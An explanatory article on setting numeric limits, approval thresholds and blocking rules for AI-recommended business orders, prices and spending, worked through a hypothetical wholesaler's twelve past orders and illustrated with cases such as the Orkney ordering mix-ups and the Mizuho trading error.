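# Upper limits and blocking rules for AI-generated business recommendations

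## What is a limit on an AI recommendation, and where does it sit?

Companies use AI systems to propose figures for routine business decisions, such as how many cases of a product to order, what price to charge or how much of an advertising budget to spend this week. Each proposed figure, such as an order of 80 cases or a price of $12, is a recommendation. A limit (or cap, or ceiling) is the largest value that a company lets through without further action. A program compares each recommendation with the limit. If the recommendation is above the limit, the program refuses it, reduces it or holds it for a person to review, depending on the company's setup.

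Besides a number, such a rule includes a measure and an escalation path, according to *Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026), an explainer on advertising software. The measure is usually the value of a single transaction. The escalation path sets out who receives the request and what happens if nobody answers. In one example, a language model agent, meaning a large language model with access to tools that makes or carries out decisions in several steps, may spend up to $20,000 per transaction. It proposes a television advertising purchase of $25,000, which is held for a human approver, who agrees on condition that reports on the campaign arrive weekly.

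### From sales data to purchase order

A hypothetical wholesaler orders one product by the case every week. Its last twelve orders were 40, 50, 45, 55, 48, 42, 70, 46, 54, 44, 60 and 46 cases, with a mean of 50 and a maximum of 70. An AI system now proposes the weekly order. One week it proposes 80 cases, which is correct because demand has risen. In another week the correct order is 50 cases, or 600 units at twelve per case, but the system enters 600 in a field that counts cases. If that order went out, the wholesaler would receive 7,200 units instead of 600.

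Both figures start from data in the company's databases on past sales, stock on hand and deliveries under way. A model turns these data into a proposed number. It may be a conventional forecasting program or a language model agent, but the difference hardly matters for the next step, the limit check. This check compares the proposed number with a limit that the wholesaler has computed from its past orders. The limit is based on a reference value, perhaps the mean of 50 or the maximum of 70, and the twelve weeks from which that value comes are the reference window. After the check, the number either appears on a buyer's screen or goes straight to the ordering system, which sends a purchase order to the supplier.

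The check uses only the proposed value and the history, or a summary of the history, and not the model's reasons. It therefore treats an 80 that reflects a real rise in demand the same as an 80 that comes from a faulty stock count. Because the check doesn't need the model's reasons, a company can put it behind any model, including one whose workings the company cannot inspect. Advertising buyers are often in that position. Digiday's *Marketers put up guardrails as AI agents reshape programmatic buying*, a report from an industry conference, describes marketers who have little insight into how an agent reaches its decisions. One speaker thought it reasonable to fear that an agent would spend a quarter's budget in a weekend. The drug company Bayer caps its buying agents' spending, partly to keep them from putting money into established data suppliers at the expense of tests with new ones.

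A company could give the check more information, such as a calendar of promotions that would explain a high order. Each addition makes the check better at distinguishing a good order of 80 from a bad one, but also makes it more like a second forecasting model, with its own data problems.

### Advice and automatic action

How much a limit check matters depends on what happens after it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, sets out a scale of human involvement. At one end, the agent proposes actions and a person reviews and approves each one. Further along, the agent acts by itself and needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a predefined amount. At the far end, the agent needs no approval, though people may audit its actions afterwards.

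If the wholesaler's buyer has to confirm every order, they will probably notice a recommendation of 600 cases, because they normally order about 50. If the ordering system sends purchase orders by itself, the limit check may be the only safeguard against ordering far too much stock. IMDA gives two further reasons for caution with agents that act. They can make decisions faster than people can detect the wrong ones, and some actions, such as entering into a contract or a sale, are hard to reverse.

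Even advice that a person must approve can need a limit, because someone who approves proposals all day may stop reading them. IMDA warns that constant review can lead to automation bias, the habit of trusting the machine's answer. The limit would mainly serve to draw the reviewer's attention to unusual cases.

Some companies let software do nearly all of the work but not take the last step. According to Coupa's *Drive smarter spend strategies with AI*, an agent from this purchasing-software company assembled 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks of live use. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* explains that a person or a separate system had to approve the release of the money. Approval by another system may involve no human judgement of the individual payment. The advertising company Fluency goes further and does not let language models execute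 anything. Rule-following software handles the spending, and campaigns start only after the advertiser's team has signed off. Rijo describes this as, in effect, a threshold of zero for the model.

### Limits before AI

Federal auditors distinguished between computers that advise and computers that act in a 1976 report to Congress. The Comptroller General of the United States' *Improvements Needed In Managing Automated Decisionmaking By Computers Throughout The Federal Government* covered computers that issued payments, bills and orders without human review, and left out systems whose recommendations people always reviewed before acting. Its main example was an inventory program that issues a purchase order whenever stock falls below a reorder point. Such a program might send every order above $5,000 to a person and release the rest without review.

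Of the 128 programs that agencies described in the survey, 35 released all their output without human review and another 42 released between 90 and 99 percent. The most common reason agencies gave for holding output for review was that the amount exceeded a dollar limit. Agencies also ran what the report calls reasonableness checks on incoming data, which rejected documents containing a number above or below a set amount. Officials admitted that wrong data could look valid and pass these checks.

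Companies apply the same kind of check to orders that people type in. Infor's *Reasonability Check at Customer Order Line Entry*, an instruction page for business software, describes a program that compares the quantity a clerk enters with either a fixed minimum and maximum or the average of the last three purchases. In its example, a customer's last three orders were 200, 150 and 175 items, an average of 175. The company tolerates a deviation of up to 200 percent for orders of that size, so a new order for 300, about 71 percent above the average, passes. An order for 750, about 329 percent above, brings up a warning, and the clerk then decides whether to accept the order.

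### Kinds of limit and kinds of mistake

Infor's warning is a soft limit, which the user may override. Nobody can override a hard limit at the moment of decision. Virginia's state purchasing system, eVA, has both types of check, although they apply to accounting years rather than quantities. Its *August 2026 Release Notes* (2026) describe an alert that blocks a duplicate requisition if its fiscal year is no longer active. On a change order, an inactive year produces only a warning, and the user can continue. The $20,000 spending authority in Rijo's example falls between the two types because the agent cannot exceed it, but a person with more authority can approve the purchase.

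The program can intercept or downgrade a recommendation that exceeds the limit, and this choice is separate from setting the limit itself. Intercepting a recommendation means stopping it before it takes effect, either permanently or until a person has reviewed it. For example, the wholesaler's system could hold the order for 600 cases until the buyer has looked at it. Downgrading a recommendation means letting it continue in a weaker form. With a limit of 100, the system could order 100 cases instead of 600 (clipping), order the same quantity as last week (a fallback), or turn the automatic order into a suggestion on the buyer's screen.

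Any of these rules can stop a correct recommendation or let a wrong one through. If the wholesaler sets the limit at 70, its largest past order, the check will block the correct order for 80. This is a false stop, and it may leave customers without goods. Cutting the order from 80 to 70 is also a false stop, though a milder one. If the wholesaler sets the limit at 1,000, the mistaken order for 600 goes through, which is a missed error.

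### Why a model would propose 600 cases

People can confuse units when ordering stock, and so can an AI system that draws on several databases, some in single units and some in cases. According to the BBC's *Orkney shop orders more Easter eggs than population*, a shop owner on the Orkney island of Sanday wanted 80 Easter eggs but ordered 80 cases, and received 720 eggs for an island of about 500 people. The Tesco supermarket in Kirkwall, also in Orkney, meant to order 380 kilograms of bananas and got 380 boxes of about 100 bananas each. Rowe, in *Orkney Islands overflowing with 'mountain' of bananas*, attributes that order to an apparent "system glitch". Both orders had the intended number but the wrong unit, so rereading the number would not have revealed the error. Comparing the order with earlier ones in the same unit might have.

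Bad input data can inflate an order even when the program works as its designers intended. In the 1970s the US Navy's supply computers kept cancelled requisitions in their records of past demand. The Comptroller General of the United States estimated that the overstated figures led to about $10 million a year in unnecessary purchases and repairs. Any limit computed from those records would also have been too high. Language models can also invent inputs. IMDA gives the example of a hallucinated inventory figure that leads later steps to reorder far too much or too little.

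An agent can also lose its record of what it has already bought. This is probably why an AI manager ordered 6,000 napkins for a small café in Stockholm, its developer told Brooks (2026) in *The barista is human*. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' orders varied from run to run under identical demand and instructions, and were occasionally extreme.

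### Stopping 600 without stopping 80

The wholesaler has to set the limit before either unusual order arrives, using only a list of twelve orders between 40 and 70 cases. Any limit from 80 to 599 would pass the correct order for 80 cases and block the wrong one for 600, but the list does not show how high a correct order might go. A limit of 70 fits the record exactly but blocks the order for 80. A limit of 500 leaves plenty of room for growth and still blocks the order for 600. However, if the correct order one week is 40 cases, the same confusion of units produces an order for 480, which a limit of 500 lets through.

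The case size makes the error in this example easier to catch than many real ones. An order multiplied by twelve is far larger than anything in the wholesaler's history. If the product came two to a case, the same mistake would turn 50 into 100. An order for 100 cases could also be correct in a good week, so a check that uses only the number and the history can't distinguish the mistake from a correct order.

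## What are the limits measured against?

The wholesaler can compare a proposed order with its past orders, with a figure set in advance, such as a budget, or with a physical fact, such as the space in its warehouse. Past orders are the most convenient because the ordering system already stores them, but six common formulas for turning them into a limit give results from 67.8 to 100 cases when applied to the same twelve orders.

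### Limits from past orders

The simplest formula is a multiple of the average: limit = m × mean. With m = 2, the wholesaler's mean of 50 gives a limit of 100. The formula doesn't account for how much the orders vary, so a product that sells between 48 and 52 cases every week gets the same limit as one that swings between 10 and 90.

A company can also base the limit on its largest past order: limit = maximum × (1 + margin). The wholesaler's limit is then 70 cases with no margin and 84 with a margin of 20 percent. This limit depends on a single order. If the week with 70 cases fell outside the reference window, the maximum would be 60, and the limit would be 72 even with the margin.

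The remaining formulas produce anomaly thresholds, which are limits that account for the spread of past values. The best known is limit = mean + k × standard deviation. To find the standard deviation, the wholesaler squares each order's distance from the mean, adds the squares to get 802, divides by one less than the number of orders (802 ÷ 11 ≈ 72.9) and takes the square root, about 8.54. With k = 3, the limit is 50 + 3 × 8.54, or about 75.6.

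One very large order pulls up both the mean and the standard deviation, so Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a handbook for quality control, recommend the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD is the median of the distances between the values and their own median. The wholesaler's median order is 47. The distances from 47 run from 1 to 23, and their median is 4. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give each value a score of 0.6745 × (value − median) ÷ MAD. The constant puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation if the data follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). They suggest flagging scores above 3.5, which sets the limit at median + 3.5 × MAD ÷ 0.6745. For the wholesaler, this is 47 + 20.8, or about 67.8.

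The quartile fence is similar. About a quarter of past orders lie below the lower quartile and about a quarter above the upper quartile, and the limit is the upper quartile plus 1.5 times the distance between the two. The wholesaler's quartiles are 44.5 and 54.5, so the limit is 54.5 + 1.5 × 10 = 69.5. Software packages define quartiles slightly differently, so another program may put the limit a case or two higher or lower.

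| Formula | Limit in cases | Effect on the past order for 70 | Effect on the correct order for 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × mean | 100 | lets it through | lets it through |
| Maximum | 70 | lets it through | blocks it |
| Maximum + 20% | 84 | lets it through | lets it through |
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 75.6 | lets it through | blocks it |
| Median + 3.5 × MAD ÷ 0.6745 | 67.8 | blocks it | blocks it |
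| Quartile fence | 69.5 | blocks it | blocks it |

All six limits stop the mistaken order for 600 cases. Only two allow the correct order for 80, and the median rule and the quartile fence would even flag the order for 70, which the wholesaler needed and sold.

Most of the other formulas would also have blocked that order when it came in week seven. The wholesaler then had only six earlier orders, all between 40 and 55 cases. Twice the mean was about 93, which would have allowed an order for 70, but the other five limits were between 55 and 67.3 and would have blocked it. The formulas look more lenient in the table because the history used there includes the order for 70.

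Iglewicz and Hoaglin wrote for analysts who search a finished dataset and can investigate whatever looks odd. They advise against using the quartile fence alone to declare a value defective, because it often flags at least one value in ordinary data. A company that automatically blocks orders using the same formula skips the investigation.

### A check against the last three orders

Infor's check on order quantities can use fixed bounds, the average of a customer's last three purchases, or the average of the last three purchases of an item by anyone. Fixed bounds work without any history, but someone has to keep them up to date. The average across all customers lets the company check a new customer's order. It works badly if a hospital and a corner shop buy the same item, because the average then depends on which of them ordered last.

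The permitted deviation from the average varies with the size of the order. In Infor's example, orders of 10 or more items may deviate by 500 percent, orders of 100 or more by 200 percent, and orders of 500 or more by 30 percent. Infor does not explain the pattern, but small orders vary a lot in percentage terms and cost little when they are wrong. For the customer with an average of 175, the order for 300 passes because it is in the middle band. The order for 750 is in the top band and far exceeds the 30 percent limit.

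For this customer, the middle band would allow orders up to 3 × 175 = 525, so every order between 100 and 500 passes. The top band allows only 1.3 × 175 = 227.5, so every order above 500 triggers a warning. The real limit is therefore 500 items, as it is for any customer whose average is between about 167 and 384. A customer who normally buys 170 items and one who normally buys 380 get the same limit, even though the check appears to be based on each customer's own history.

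If the wholesaler used this table for its own purchases, the average of its last three orders (44, 60 and 46) would be 50 cases. The order for 80 is 60 percent above that average and would pass, as would any order up to 150 cases. The order for 600 would trigger a warning.

### An expected price plus a tolerance

Price limits need a different kind of reference, because last year's average price is of little use if the supplier has since changed its prices. Amazon Business' *Using order safeguards*, a guide for companies that connect their purchasing software to Amazon's marketplace for businesses, describes a limit that uses no price history. The purchasing software sends the expected price with each order, and the company sets a tolerance in its account. The formula is limit = expected price × (1 + tolerance). If the expected price of a pack of pencils is $10 and the tolerance is 20 percent,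 Amazon fills the order at any price up to $12.

According to Amazon Business' *Ordering API overview*, Amazon rejects any line of an order whose price is above the limit and continues with the others. Amazon Business (2019) introduced the tolerances because an item's price could change between when an employee filled a cart and when the company approved the purchase.

The check was designed for price changes, and it doesn't test whether the expected price was reasonable. If an AI agent expects the pencils to cost $100, the limit becomes $120. A company can avoid this by taking the expected price from a source the agent cannot change. SAP's *Set Tolerance Limits for Price Variance*, instructions for a widely used business system, describes a check that compares the price on a purchase order with the price in the company's own record for that material. The company can set the tolerance as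 a percentage, an amount of money, or both. Using both makes sense because 20 percent is ten cents on a 50-cent part and $10,000 on a $50,000 machine. A stored price goes out of date, so after a general price rise, correct orders exceed the limit until someone updates the record.

Neither price check would stop the wholesaler's order for 600 cases, since the price per case is normal. According to Amazon Business' *Punchout order safeguards*, the "Quantity" safeguard controls what happens when the seller has too few units, so it does not limit the size of an order. Amazon can also compare the cost of a line and of the whole order with the purchasing software's expected costs. However, if the software has multiplied the right price by the wrong quantity, its expected costs contain the same error and the figures agree.

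### Budgets, storage space and expected demand

When the limit is measured against a budget, it equals the budget minus the amount already spent. Advertising platforms use a looser version because demand for advertising space varies from day to day. According to Google's *Why daily costs might exceed your average daily budget*, most campaigns can spend up to twice their average daily budget on any one day and up to 30.4 times it in a month. An advertiser who sets $100 a day may pay $200 on a busy day, but no more than $3,040 in the month. If the campaign spent $200 every day, it would reach the monthly limit on the sixteenth day and stop.

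A budget can serve as a limit from the first day of a new campaign or product, and past overspending does not raise it. But it only shows what the company is prepared to spend. If the wholesaler has $12,000 for the month and a case costs $20, an order for 600 cases fits the budget exactly.

Storage space sets a limit that nobody has to estimate: capacity − stock on hand − orders on the way. The company can add whatever it expects to sell before the delivery arrives. If the wholesaler has room for 150 cases, holds 30 and has nothing on order, it can take at least 120, so the order for 80 fits but the order for 600 does not. Suppliers may also cap the size of each order. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026), a study of language models that advise managers on stock, includes both kinds of limit in its test problems. These limits hold however demand changes. In a large warehouse, though, the storage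 limit may be so far above any sensible order that it catches almost nothing.

A company can also measure limits against what customers bought instead of what it ordered. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) uses a conventional ordering formula as a baseline for its AI agents. The formula estimates demand until the next delivery can arrive, sets a target stock level and orders enough to reach it. If deliveries take several weeks, one busy week raises the estimate for the whole wait, and the formula orders too much. The study therefore caps each order at one period's expected demand plus a safety margin. If the wholesaler's weekly demand had the same mean and spread as its orders, a margin of two standard deviations would put this cap at about 67 cases.

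Demand is often a better reference than past orders, because past orders also reflect how the buyer chose to order. A buyer who orders every second week places orders twice as large as weekly demand. If the company later switches to weekly ordering, a limit based on the old orders will be about twice as high as it should be.

### Too little history

A new product has no mean, maximum or quartile. The baseline in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* starts with five past observations of demand, which is enough to estimate a mean and a standard deviation, but not very accurately. Other programs make no suggestions until they have more data. Amazon's machine-learning model recommends tolerances for a customer's account, but only for groups with more than 300 completed orders and more than 10 rejected ones in the last six months, according to Amazon Business' *Order Safeguard Recommendations Launch*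 (2024). Acumatica's *AI Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a business program that flags unusual figures, including costs in purchase orders, and gives each result a confidence rating based on how much data there is and how consistently the user has grouped it.

A long history can still contain few orders. Suppose the wholesaler orders 60 cases of another product in two weeks out of twelve and nothing in the other ten. The mean is 10, so a limit of twice the mean is 20 cases and blocks every normal order. The median rule and the quartile fence set even lower limits, both zero, because most of the values are zero. The median rule also fails for a very steady product. If the wholesaler orders exactly 50 cases in most weeks, the MAD is zero, and the rule flags an order for 51.

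One remedy is to leave out the empty periods. The US Drug Enforcement Administration's *Chemical Handler's Manual* (2004) did this in a voluntary formula for distributors of medicines that contain certain regulated chemicals. For each item, the distributor added up twelve months of purchases by all customers of the same type, such as pharmacies, at one distribution centre. It then divided the total by the number of customer-months, leaving out any month in which a customer bought none of the item. A customer who bought more than 3 times this average in a month, or 8 times for less strictly controlled products, appeared on a report of suspicious orders.

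For example, if pharmacies bought 6,000 packs in 60 customer-months, the average would be 100 and the monthly limit 300 with a factor of 3. If the distributor also counted 60 months without purchases, the limit would be 150. The formula pools customers, so it also gives a limit for a pharmacy that opened last week. But a small pharmacy that normally buys 20 packs a month can buy 300 without exceeding the limit. DEA has since marked the manual as obsolete, and DEA's *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A* explains that its regulations set no numeric thresholds for orders of controlled substances.

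### Seasons

Suppose a wholesaler orders about 20 cases of ice cream a week in winter and 100 in summer. The mean over the whole year is 60, so a limit of twice the mean is 120. That limit allows an order for 110 cases in January, which is more than five times what the wholesaler needs. If the reference window covers only the last twelve weeks, the limit in spring is about 40, and it blocks the first correct summer orders.

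The course notes *Descriptive Statistics-Based Methods for Outlier Detection in Time Series* recommend using a separate mean and standard deviation for each season. A temperature of 75°F, for example, is unremarkable over a year but clearly abnormal for January. Infor's *Buying Patterns per Customer* describes a similar approach in business software, with separate demand statistics for days of the week, for weeks, and for periods such as major holidays and sales campaigns. The program can then use these statistics when it checks order quantities.

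Each split leaves fewer orders to compute a limit from. Five years of weekly records contain about 260 orders, but only five for the week before Christmas. For the busiest weeks of the year, when a false stop loses the most sales, the company may have to use figures from similar products or have a buyer set the limit.

### Errors that stay in the record

Suppose the order for 600 cases is not blocked and enters the wholesaler's history, while the oldest order, for 40 cases, drops out of the twelve-week window. Twice the mean rises from 100 to 193, and the mean plus three standard deviations rises from 75.6 to 573. The maximum becomes 600, or 720 with the 20 percent margin, so the same mistake would pass next time with or without the margin. The median rule rises only from 67.8 to 74.9 and the quartile fence from 69.5 to 75.5, because the 600 affects them only as one more high order.

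The error can also be hard to find afterwards. Iglewicz and Hoaglin show that no value in a sample of n can lie more than (n − 1) ÷ √n standard deviations from the mean, because an extreme value also increases the standard deviation. For ten values the maximum is 2.85, so a search for values more than three standard deviations away will never find any. In their example, eight values lie between 2.1 and 2.6 and two are obviously wrong, at 8.2 and 8.3. The two wrong values are less than two standard deviations from the mean, but they score about 26 under the median rule. A new order is easier to judge because it is not yet part of the history. An order of 600 is about 64 standard deviations above the mean of the wholesaler's original twelve orders.

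The median rule is therefore a good tool for cleaning old records. Hyndman's *hampel_anomalies*, a function for the statistics language R, applies a version of the rule in a window that moves along the series and compares each value with its neighbours. Because the window extends to both sides of each value, the function cannot flag the most recent values and would need changes before it could check this week's order.

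Staff can also mark unusual orders by hand. *Enter Abnormal Demand*, from IFS, another maker of business software, describes a check box for this on each line of a customer's order. Users cannot change the setting after the program has included the delivery in its periodic statistics. If someone mistakenly marked the wholesaler's genuine order for 70 as abnormal and the program left it out, the mean plus three standard deviations would fall from 75.6 to 66.3, and the next order for 70 would trigger a false stop.

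Some accounting programs build the reference from past data without showing the user a formula. Sage Intacct's *Identify high-risk transactions using Ai-driven anomaly detection for AP Automation* describes a feature that analyses a supplier's billing patterns and flags unusual amounts but does not block anyone from posting them. If an old error has distorted the pattern, the user sees no limit that might look too high and reveal the error.

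### Quantity, price and total value

In 2005 the brokerage Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share of a recruiting company, J-Com, for 610,000 yen (about $5,000). It instead entered an order to sell 610,000 shares for 1 yen each and lost at least 27 billion yen, according to CBS News' *Stock Trade Typo Costs Firm $225M*. Both orders had the same total value, so a limit on value could not have blocked only the mistaken one. J-Com's shares had never traded before that day, so there were no past trades to base a limit on, but a limit based on the number of shares in existence could have caught the mistake, because the order was for 41 times that many.

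Rules for automated trading now require separate limits on an order's price, value and volume. The UK sets this requirement in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, part of its rules for investment firms. ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, expects firms to have all three limits for every instrument they trade by algorithm, according to its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). A firm that leaves one out has to justify it, for instance on the grounds that people trade that instrument by value rather than by number of units.

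The wholesaler needs separate limits for the same reason. If a case costs $20, a normal order for 50 costs $1,000, and the company might set a value limit of $2,000. If a faulty record lists the price as $1, the order for 600 cases appears to cost $600 and passes. A quantity limit would catch it, but would miss an order for 50 cases at $200 each, which costs $10,000. Value is more useful than quantity for totals across products, because a total of 300 cases means little if some contain matches and others champagne.

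A company also has to decide what each limit applies to. Amazon's checks cover the unit price, the cost of a line and the cost of the whole order. A limit on lines alone would let through an order for forty products, each at 1.9 times its usual quantity, even though the whole order would cost nearly twice as much as usual. Limits per period, such as Google's monthly maximum, cover several orders together. The wholesaler's limit of 100 cases per order lets through two orders for 80 in the same week, while a limit of 100 cases per week would stop the second. ESMA likewise expects trading firms that split a large order into small ones to check the running total as well as each part.

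Prices need a limit over time as well. Suppose an AI system resets a product's price every day, and the company caps each new price at 20 percent above the previous day's. The system could raise the price by 10 percent a day without exceeding the limit, and after a week the product would cost almost twice as much. The UK trading rules require price limits both for each order and over a set period. A shop could do the same by also comparing each new price with the price a month earlier.

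## What happens to a recommendation that breaks the limit?

When a recommendation exceeds the limit, the company's software can do anything from making a note of it to cancelling the order. The table lists eight responses, from mildest to strictest. The limit in these examples is 70 cases, the wholesaler's largest past order. For each response, the table compares the correct order for 80 cases with the mistaken order for 600 in a week when the wholesaler needs 50.

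| Response | Cost if the order for 80 is correct | Effect if the order for 600 is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | None | 600 cases arrive, and the log helps to explain why |
| Warn the buyer | A moment's attention | Prevents the order only if the buyer reads the warning and acts |
| Ask the model to justify or recompute | A short delay, and the model may abandon a correct figure | The model may find the mistake or repeat it |
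| Clip to 70 | 10 cases too few | 20 cases too many instead of 550, but the mistake may go unnoticed |
| Fall back on last week's order of 46 | 34 cases too few | 4 cases too few |
| Turn the order into a suggestion | No delivery unless the buyer places the order | The buyer will probably notice the mistake |
| Hold for approval | A delay, or no delivery if nobody answers | Nothing goes out until someone has looked at it |
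| Reject | 80 cases too few unless someone starts again | 50 cases too few unless someone starts again |

### From a log entry to a refusal

Logging is mainly useful for trying out a limit before enforcing it. *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes how to test rules for AI agents on live requests without blocking any of them. The software counts how many decisions each rule would have changed. For the wholesaler, such a count would show how often a limit of 70 would stop an order, but someone would still have to check how many of those orders were correct.

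Users can click past a warning, as a trader at the bank Citigroup did in 2022. If the ordering system sends purchase orders automatically, nobody sees the warning in time to stop them, so the warning works no better than a log entry.

The software can also return the recommendation to the model. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent toolkit, describes checks on tool calls, which are an agent's requests to run a program such as the ordering system. A check can allow the call, reject it with a message to the model, or halt the run. The message gives the model a chance to correct itself. Asking the model to recompute from fresh data is safer than asking it to justify its figure, because a model that has misread a stock count will probably cite the same wrong count.

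*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of research on AI systems that learn by trial and error, calls clipping "action projection" and a fallback "action replacement". It also covers action masking, which lets the system choose only from safe actions. An order form that accepts no number above 70 would work this way, but the wholesaler might never learn that the model had confused cases with units. The safety guarantees in this research depend on a model of which actions are safe. Twelve past orders don't provide one, since even 70 cases is too many in a week when the wholesaler needs 40.

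Turning an automatic order into a suggestion is easy if the software already supports both. Microsoft's purchasing agent for suppliers can send its emails immediately or save them as drafts for a person to review. SAP's replenishment software won't automatically release an order proposal that fails a release condition, so someone has to release it by hand.

Holding a recommendation for approval is more complicated. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the agent's run pauses before the action, and the company's software receives a request to approve or reject that action. The software can store the paused run and resume it later.

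A rejection can cover more than the item that breaks the limit. Amazon Business lets a company choose whether a price above the tolerance removes only that item or cancels the entire order. Cancelling the order makes sense if the items are useless without each other, but otherwise one overpriced pack of pencils can delay everything else.

Hospitals have tried strict stops on doctors' orders, with mixed results. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* cites a hospital system that made doctors phone the laboratory to repeat a test. Doctors overrode only 3 percent of the stops, and the hospital avoided costs of $183,586 over two years, not counting the doctors' time on the phone. Some doctors may have given up on a useful test to avoid the call, so the low figure doesn't prove that the other 97 percent of tests were unnecessary. A stop can also do harm.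 *Planning for the Unexpected and Unintended Effects of mHealth Interventions*, a review, cites a trial by Strom and colleagues in which an alert against a dangerous drug combination delayed urgent treatment for some patients.

### A rule with two thresholds

A company can use a mild response for orders slightly above the limit and a strict one for orders far above it. For the wholesaler, the rule could look like this:

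```
first_limit  = 70     # largest past order
second_limit = 140    # twice the largest past order

save the proposed quantity q
if q <= first_limit:
    order q
else if q <= second_limit:
    order first_limit and show q to the buyer
else:
    order nothing and send q to the buyer for review
```

An order for 60 cases is below the first limit and goes out unchanged. An order for 80 is between the two limits, so the wholesaler orders 70 and the buyer can add the other ten. An order for 600 is above the second limit, so it doesn't go out until the buyer has reviewed it.

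If a case holds 12 units and the model confuses units with cases, the second limit catches the error whenever the correct order is at least 12 cases, because the mistaken order is then at least 144 (12 × 12). If a case holds two units, the same error turns a correct order of 50 cases into 100, which falls in the middle band. The wholesaler then orders 70 cases and depends on the buyer to ask why the model recommended 100.

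Commercial software already uses a similar rule for orders that are too small. According to SAP's *Restriction Check During Automatic Replenishment Planning*, the program cancels the whole proposal and reports an exception if an order falls too far below the required minimum. Otherwise, it tries to adjust the order to meet the minimum. With a minimum of 100 cases, for instance, it might raise a 90-case order to 100 but cancel a 20-case order.

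### Clipping or intercepting

Clipping, which reduces a recommendation to the limit, works well when the recommendation is in the right direction but too large. After a busy week, a forecasting program may correctly predict higher demand but overestimate the increase, and recommend ordering 80 cases when 72 would be enough. If the limit is 70, clipping the order leaves the wholesaler only two cases short.

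Clipping doesn't suit a units mistake, because the result depends on the limit, not on what the wholesaler needed. If the limit is 20 percent above the largest past order, the wholesaler orders 84 cases instead of 600, whether it needed 50 or 10. An order for 84 looks normal for a product with rising sales, so nobody has a reason to look for the mistake.

Suppose the wholesaler sells 50 cases every week, and the model correctly calculates how many cases it needs to bring stock up to 50 but always enters the quantity in units instead of cases. In the first week, the model enters 600 and the wholesaler receives 84. After a week's sales, 34 cases are left, so the wholesaler needs 16 more. The model enters 192, and the wholesaler receives 84 again. If deliveries arrive immediately, the orders over six weeks are 84, 84, 0, 84, 0 and 84. A buyer who sees only these orders might blame an erratic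 forecast and would be unlikely to suspect that the model had confused cases with units.

*Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (Pillard, 2017), a federal appeals court opinion, describes how employees of Masters, a US drug distributor, removed warning signs by hand in much the same way. For each drug, the company's program set a pharmacy's limit at its highest monthly total from the previous six months. If the pharmacy's orders over 30 days exceeded that limit, the program held the latest order for staff to investigate. Masters had to report suspicious orders to the DEA. Instead, employees deleted some held orders, cut others to a normal size and shipped them without a report. The cuts may have reduced the supply of oxycodone, an addictive painkiller, but they also kept the DEA from learning that pharmacies had tried to buy unusual amounts, which was strong evidence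 of illegal activity. The DEA revoked the company's registration to sell such drugs, and the court upheld the decision.

Intercepting the order for 600 exposes the fault. If the buyer corrects it to 50 the same day, the wholesaler loses only a few minutes. If the buyer is away and the supplier's deadline passes, the wholesaler receives nothing and its customers find an empty shelf. Intercepting a correct order can be worse. Clipping the order for 80 leaves the wholesaler ten cases short, and if the order is held and nobody responds, it receives none of the 80.

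The wholesaler can avoid much of this loss by ordering last week's 46 cases while the buyer reviews the 600. Customers then get most of what they want, and the buyer still sees the original number. Shops can do the same with prices by keeping yesterday's price until someone reviews the new one. This approach works less well for payments, because an invoice that is ten times too high has no harmless default amount. According to *Issuing real-time authorizations*, documentation from the payments company Stripe, a business can set the amount itself for some card payments but can only approve or decline the rest.

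### Alerts and stops

AI providers charge companies by usage, and their billing tools distinguish alerts from hard limits. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a spend alert sends a notification while requests continue, whereas a hard spend limit makes further requests fail with an error. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a similar choice between "Alerts only" and "Spend cap enforcement". In Anthropic's *Create and manage Workspaces in the Claude Console*, the monthly limit and the email notification are separate settings, so a team that sets only the notification has no cap of its own.

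Customers can easily confuse alerts with hard limits, especially if a provider changes its system. In *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, customers complained that OpenAI had turned their monthly cap into an alert without notice. A user in another thread, *Project limits not being respected*, wrote that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed the same change for individual projects, although the documentation still described a limit. OpenAI now offers hard limits for both.

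An alert is only useful if someone reads it in time. If a faulty agent spends $50 an hour and the alert arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday, it will have spent another $3,150 by 9 a.m. on Monday. A stop would prevent nearly all of that, but it would also interrupt work if the spending were legitimate. Providers therefore send alerts before the stop takes effect. According to Anthropic's *Giving admins more visibility and control over Claude spend*, administrators receive alerts at 75 and 90 percent of the organisation's limit, which gives them time to raise it before anyone loses access.

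Early alerts work for spending because it builds up gradually. They don't warn the wholesaler about an order for 600 cases, because that single order is already far above the limit.

Even a hard limit on total spending can let some excess through. Google Cloud allows requests in progress to finish and advises customers to set the cap slightly below the amount they can afford. Similarly, if two ordering agents check a weekly limit of 100 cases at the same moment, each may find no orders yet and order 80 cases.

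### The order of checks

If all checks can only allow or refuse, their order doesn't matter. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes such a system for AI agents, in which one rule forbidding an action overrides any number of rules permitting it.

The sequence of checks matters because clipping changes the quantity that later checks receive. Suppose the wholesaler also stops orders above its value limit of $2,000, or 100 cases at $20 each. If the quantity check runs first and cuts 600 cases to 70, the value check receives an order worth $1,400 and lets it through. If the value check runs first, it receives an order worth $12,000 and stops it. The wholesaler should therefore apply every check that can stop an order to the original quantity.

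The final order quantity needs a check too. If the supplier sells only full pallets of 24 cases, a program may take an order that was cut to the 70-case limit and round it up to 72. People also change orders after a check. In SAP's replenishment software, a user can run the release check again on an order proposal, but the program changes the release status only if the new result is worse. A buyer therefore can't use a second check to get a blocked order released automatically.

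In OpenAI's toolkit, a check on the user's request runs alongside the agent by default. This saves time, but the agent may already have used its tools by the time the request fails the check. If one of those tools sends purchase orders, the company should make the agent wait for the check's result.

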